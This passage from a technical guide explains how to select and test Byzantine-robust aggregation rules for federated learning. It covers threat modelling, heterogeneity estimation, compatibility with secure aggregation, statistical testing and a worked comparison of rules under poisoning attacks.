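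Ordinary retraining could reach higher accuracy than FedRecover with the same amount of communication. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% using 40 rounds' worth of exact updates, while 40 rounds of normal training with only the honest clients reached about 80%. FedRecover also depends on accurate detection. On FEMNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%, and FedRecover raised it only to 67% when the server missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly excluded 30% of the honest clients.

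### Who could send a bad update?

Before comparing rules, a practitioner needs to decide which failures to guard against. This means writing down what an attacker would want, what they could know and what they could change, as in the scheme that Shejwalkar and colleagues use. The list should also include accidental faults.

A practitioner should first consider the attacker's aim, because it can rule out otherwise good defences. Dao and colleagues found that the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are poor candidates when the main danger is a backdoor that attackers reinforce round after round. If the attack causes only a small loss of accuracy, the operator may never notice it. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only about 80% under attack. The operator has no undamaged model for comparison and may assume that 80% is the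 best possible.

How much protection a system needs depends on its task as well as on how many clients an attacker could control, which varies between systems. Khan and colleagues tested plain averaging on a language task built from the posts of about 342,000 Stack Overflow users. A strong attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious but none when fewer than 2% were. In earlier tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, far smaller shares of malicious clients lowered accuracy on three other datasets. Practitioners therefore have to test whether rare attackers are harmless on their own task.

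### Measuring heterogeneity

How much honest clients differ affects almost every choice of defence, and the operator can measure this in a pilot run with trusted clients. By measuring the average squared distance of their gradients from the mean at two batch sizes, the operator can separate the two terms given earlier, the noise $\sigma^2/B$ and the lasting differences $\zeta^2$.

Suppose the average squared distance is 5 with batches of 32 and 2 with batches of 128. The difference gives

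$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{32}-\frac{1}{128}\Big)=3,$$

so $\sigma^2=128$ and $\zeta^2=1$. With batches of 32, noise then accounts for four-fifths of the spread, so larger batches or client momentum should help. If the distance had fallen only from 5 to 4.7, most of the spread would come from the data. Nearest-neighbour mixing or adaptive clipping would then be better candidates.

The server can measure this spread without seeing any client's update, because

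$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2=\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2-\lVert\bar x\rVert^2 .$$

The server can estimate the spread of client updates from the average update and the average squared length, so each client only has to send one extra number, the squared length of its update. A malicious client could report a false length, which is one reason to run the pilot with trusted clients, such as a company's employees. However, employees may have more similar data than customers do, so the pilot may underestimate the spread.

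For tests on stored data, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* recommends dividing the examples by their real source, such as the user or hospital. It recommends this because splits with a fixed Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ usually vary only the mix of labels, and training on them tends to be faster and smoother than in real systems. A Dirichlet split is still useful as a second test, because the experimenter can vary $\alpha$ to see where a rule starts to fail.

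### Setting the number of attackers

Many rules require as input the largest number of attackers in any round, which can be much higher than the average. Suppose 1% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 50 clients per round. Each round then contains 0.5 attackers on average. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that at least one round contains more than four attackers is about 14%, and the chance that at least one contains more than five is about 1%.

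An operator who wants to be 99% sure of covering every round would therefore set $f=5$. The trimmed mean would then discard ten of the 50 values for each parameter, which reduces accuracy somewhat when clients differ. Setting $f$ too low is usually worse, as the earlier tests with 16 clients showed.

### Which rules can run at all?

Some rules need information that the server doesn't have. FLTrust needs clean data, and ensembles that choose by validation accuracy need validation data. FLDetector and FedRecover need a record of each client's earlier updates, which makes them unsuitable for large populations. In the Stack Overflow test, the server drew 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. That made 75,000 selections from about 342,000 clients, so most clients never took part and few did so more than once.

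Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, excludes more rules. It protects privacy, since an individual update can reveal something about a client's data, but *CQSA* (2026) points out that it can stop the server from detecting Byzantine clients. Plain averaging needs only the sum, but Krum, the median and the trimmed mean compare individual updates. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) noted that it was unclear which robust rules could run efficiently under secure aggregation.

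Norm clipping is one of the easier cases because each client can shorten its own update and attach a range proof, which shows that a number lies within a limit without revealing the number. The overhead of these proofs was still an open research problem in 2019.

RFA's version of the geometric median can also run under secure aggregation. But Pillutla and colleagues assume that clients follow the averaging protocol, even if they submit malicious updates, and state that no rule built from secure averages can withstand clients that also cheat during the averaging. An attacker who can replace the training software can probably replace the averaging code too, so RFA under secure aggregation is better suited to faults and poisoned data than to fully compromised clients.

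*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) uses two servers instead of one. Each client splits its update into two parts, neither of which reveals the update, and sends one part to each server. The servers jointly compute the distance between every pair of updates. One server sees these distances and uses them to run a rule such as Multi-Krum, while the other sees only the final aggregate. The method works only for distance-based rules, and only if the servers don't pool their data.

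Another option is to apply secure aggregation within groups of clients and then run a robust rule on the group averages. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) does this because computing robust rules under encryption quickly becomes impractical. The approach works with most rules but has the same weakness as bucketing. With 100 clients in groups of ten, five attackers in different groups would spoil half of the averages. Smaller groups would limit the damage but hide each client's update among fewer others.

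*ByzSFL* (2025) keeps the updates encrypted while weighting them against a reference update, which the server computes from its own validation data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that it followed the rules without revealing its data. Like FLTrust, it needs suitable data on the server.

| Rule | How it can run under secure aggregation | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|
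| Plain averaging | directly | nothing further |
| Norm clipping | clients clip and prove the length | affordable range proofs |
| Geometric median | repeated secure averages | clients that follow the averaging protocol |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | two servers compute distances | servers that don't collude |
| Median and trimmed mean | applied to group averages | few groups with attackers |
| Weights based on trusted data | encrypted weighting with proofs | clean data on the server |

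Some operators also add random noise to protect privacy. This can weaken the defence, so an operator who needs both should test them together at the noise level planned for the real system. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tested the combination on a simulated fraud and clinical-risk task with 20 clients, a quarter of them Byzantine. The measure was the F1 score for the rare class, which reflects both how many rare cases the model finds and how many of its alarms are correct. The trimmed mean with privacy noise scored about four times as high as plain averaging, and the trimmed mean without noise scored higher still. The benefit shrank as the noise increased.

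### Testing the remaining rules

The remaining candidates should include plain averaging and, where possible, norm clipping, because both need little computation. The software library from González and colleagues can run much of the comparison. The user lists the rules, attacks, numbers of attackers and levels of heterogeneity in one file, and the library trains a model for each combination. It then plots a grid of each rule's worst-case accuracy against the number of attackers and the heterogeneity. The practitioner's estimates of these two quantities are uncertain, so a rule that also does well in neighbouring cells is safer than one that does well only in the expected cell.

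The library's tuned versions of ALIE and IPM are much harder to withstand than fixed attacks. But they maximise the error in each round, which may not do the most damage over a whole training run. The library's attacks are also untargeted, so anyone worried about backdoors needs further tests, such as those in BackFed.

An adaptive attack usually has to be written for the specific defence. To attack FLDetector, Khan and colleagues identified the quantity it measures, worked out what value an honest client would have, and looked for a harmful update with the same value. Against norm clipping, the same method would give an update exactly at the threshold, and against a rule that ignores clients beyond a certain distance, one just inside that distance.

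Repeated runs with different random seeds show whether a difference between two rules is real. If each rule's accuracy varies by about 5 points between runs, five runs per rule can reliably separate only rules that differ by about 6 points or more. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 50 runs per rule. Using the same seeds for every rule can reduce this number, because some of the variation then affects all rules equally.

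Testing five rules against six attacks, with three numbers of attackers, three data splits and five seeds, takes 1,350 runs. A practitioner can instead run every combination once, which takes 270 runs, and repeat only those involving rules that could still be the best. The chosen rule then needs a final test with new seeds, because the best of several noisy results is often partly luck. If five equally good rules each had five runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest average would overstate that rule's accuracy by about 2.6 points.

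Overall accuracy can also hide which clients and classes an attack harms most. When Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, the shared model's accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, and most clients were below 66%. In another test, they removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one. Under attack, the model reached 48% overall accuracy, higher than the 43% it reached with balanced classes. The one common class dominated the overall figure, and average accuracy per class was only 27%. An operator should therefore compare rules on accuracy for each client and class, including the lowest values.

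### A worked choice

Al-Masri tested FedTether on CIFAR-10 with three attackers among ten clients, and reported enough results for older rules to show how the final choice works. The first three columns give Al-Masri's accuracies, averaged over five runs, and the last three are calculated from them. Regret is calculated across these five rules only.

| Rule | ALIE | Sign flipping | Gaussian noise | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
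|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 | 44.2 | 9.4 | 63.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 | 55.8 | 46.9 | 18.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 | 38.6 | 9.6 | 63.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 38.7 | 29.4 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 60.2 | 7.2 |

RFA matches or beats the three other robust rules under every attack, so the choice is between RFA and plain averaging. RFA's worst case is 51 points better than plain averaging's, and RFA never falls more than 7.2 points behind the best rule. Someone who can't predict the attack would choose RFA.

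The trimmed mean may have done badly under noise because of its settings. With three attackers, dropping three values at each end would have removed every value outside the range of the honest clients' values, so the test probably dropped fewer. If it dropped two, one attacker's value would remain in the average whenever all three fell on the same side, which would happen for about a quarter of the parameters. Multi-Krum, by contrast, was given the true number of attackers. A practitioner should correct a setting like this before rejecting a rule.

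Someone who can estimate how often each attack occurs may prefer plain averaging. Suppose every training run faces either ALIE or Gaussian noise, and noise has probability $p$. Averaging has the higher expected accuracy if

$$68.1(1-p)+9.4\,p>60.9(1-p)+72.6\,p ,$$

which means that $p$ must be below $7.2/70.4$, or about 10%. Averaging gains 7.2 points when the attack is ALIE but loses 63.2 when it is noise. If the alternatives were ALIE and sign flipping instead, averaging would stay ahead until sign flipping made up about 59% of cases.

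The 10% threshold is uncertain because ALIE accuracy varied between runs by about 5 points for averaging and 6 for RFA. If the runs were independent, the 7.2-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Changing the gap by one standard error in either direction gives thresholds between 5.5% and 14.5%. RFA's 5-point lead under sign flipping is even less certain, because averaging's accuracy under that attack varied by almost 11 points between runs.

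Most training runs may face no attack, so the accuracy a defence loses without one also matters. In the CIFAR-10 simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues, RFA scored 2 points below plain averaging when there were no attackers. Bulyan lost 5.5 points, Multi-Krum and DnC about half a point each, and the trimmed mean nothing. Suppose RFA also lost 2 points in Al-Masri's setup, and Gaussian noise were the only danger. Plain averaging would then have higher expected accuracy than RFA only if noise affected fewer than about 3% of training runs.

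Expected accuracy counts every lost point equally, which may not suit the application. An operator will notice a model that scores 9% and can train it again, so the harm may be only a few days' delay. The 7-point gap between RFA and averaging under ALIE, where RFA does worse, is harder to notice and could last for years. On the other hand, an application may need a minimum accuracy. If the minimum is 60%, RFA is the only rule in the table whose average meets it under all three attacks. But its average under sign flipping is 60.2%, with a spread of 6.4 points, so nearly half of runs would probably fall below the minimum.

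These tests left out adaptive attacks and several common fixed ones. RFA did well here but isn't a safe default, because the geometric median, which it uses, fell to chance accuracy or close to it in other tests with non-IID data. The same calculation using results from the practitioner's own task can give a different answer.

If no rule reaches the required accuracy under a plausible attack, choosing the rule with the smallest regret doesn't make the system safe. The operator then has to make the attack harder, for example by checking that clients run the official software or by limiting who can join.
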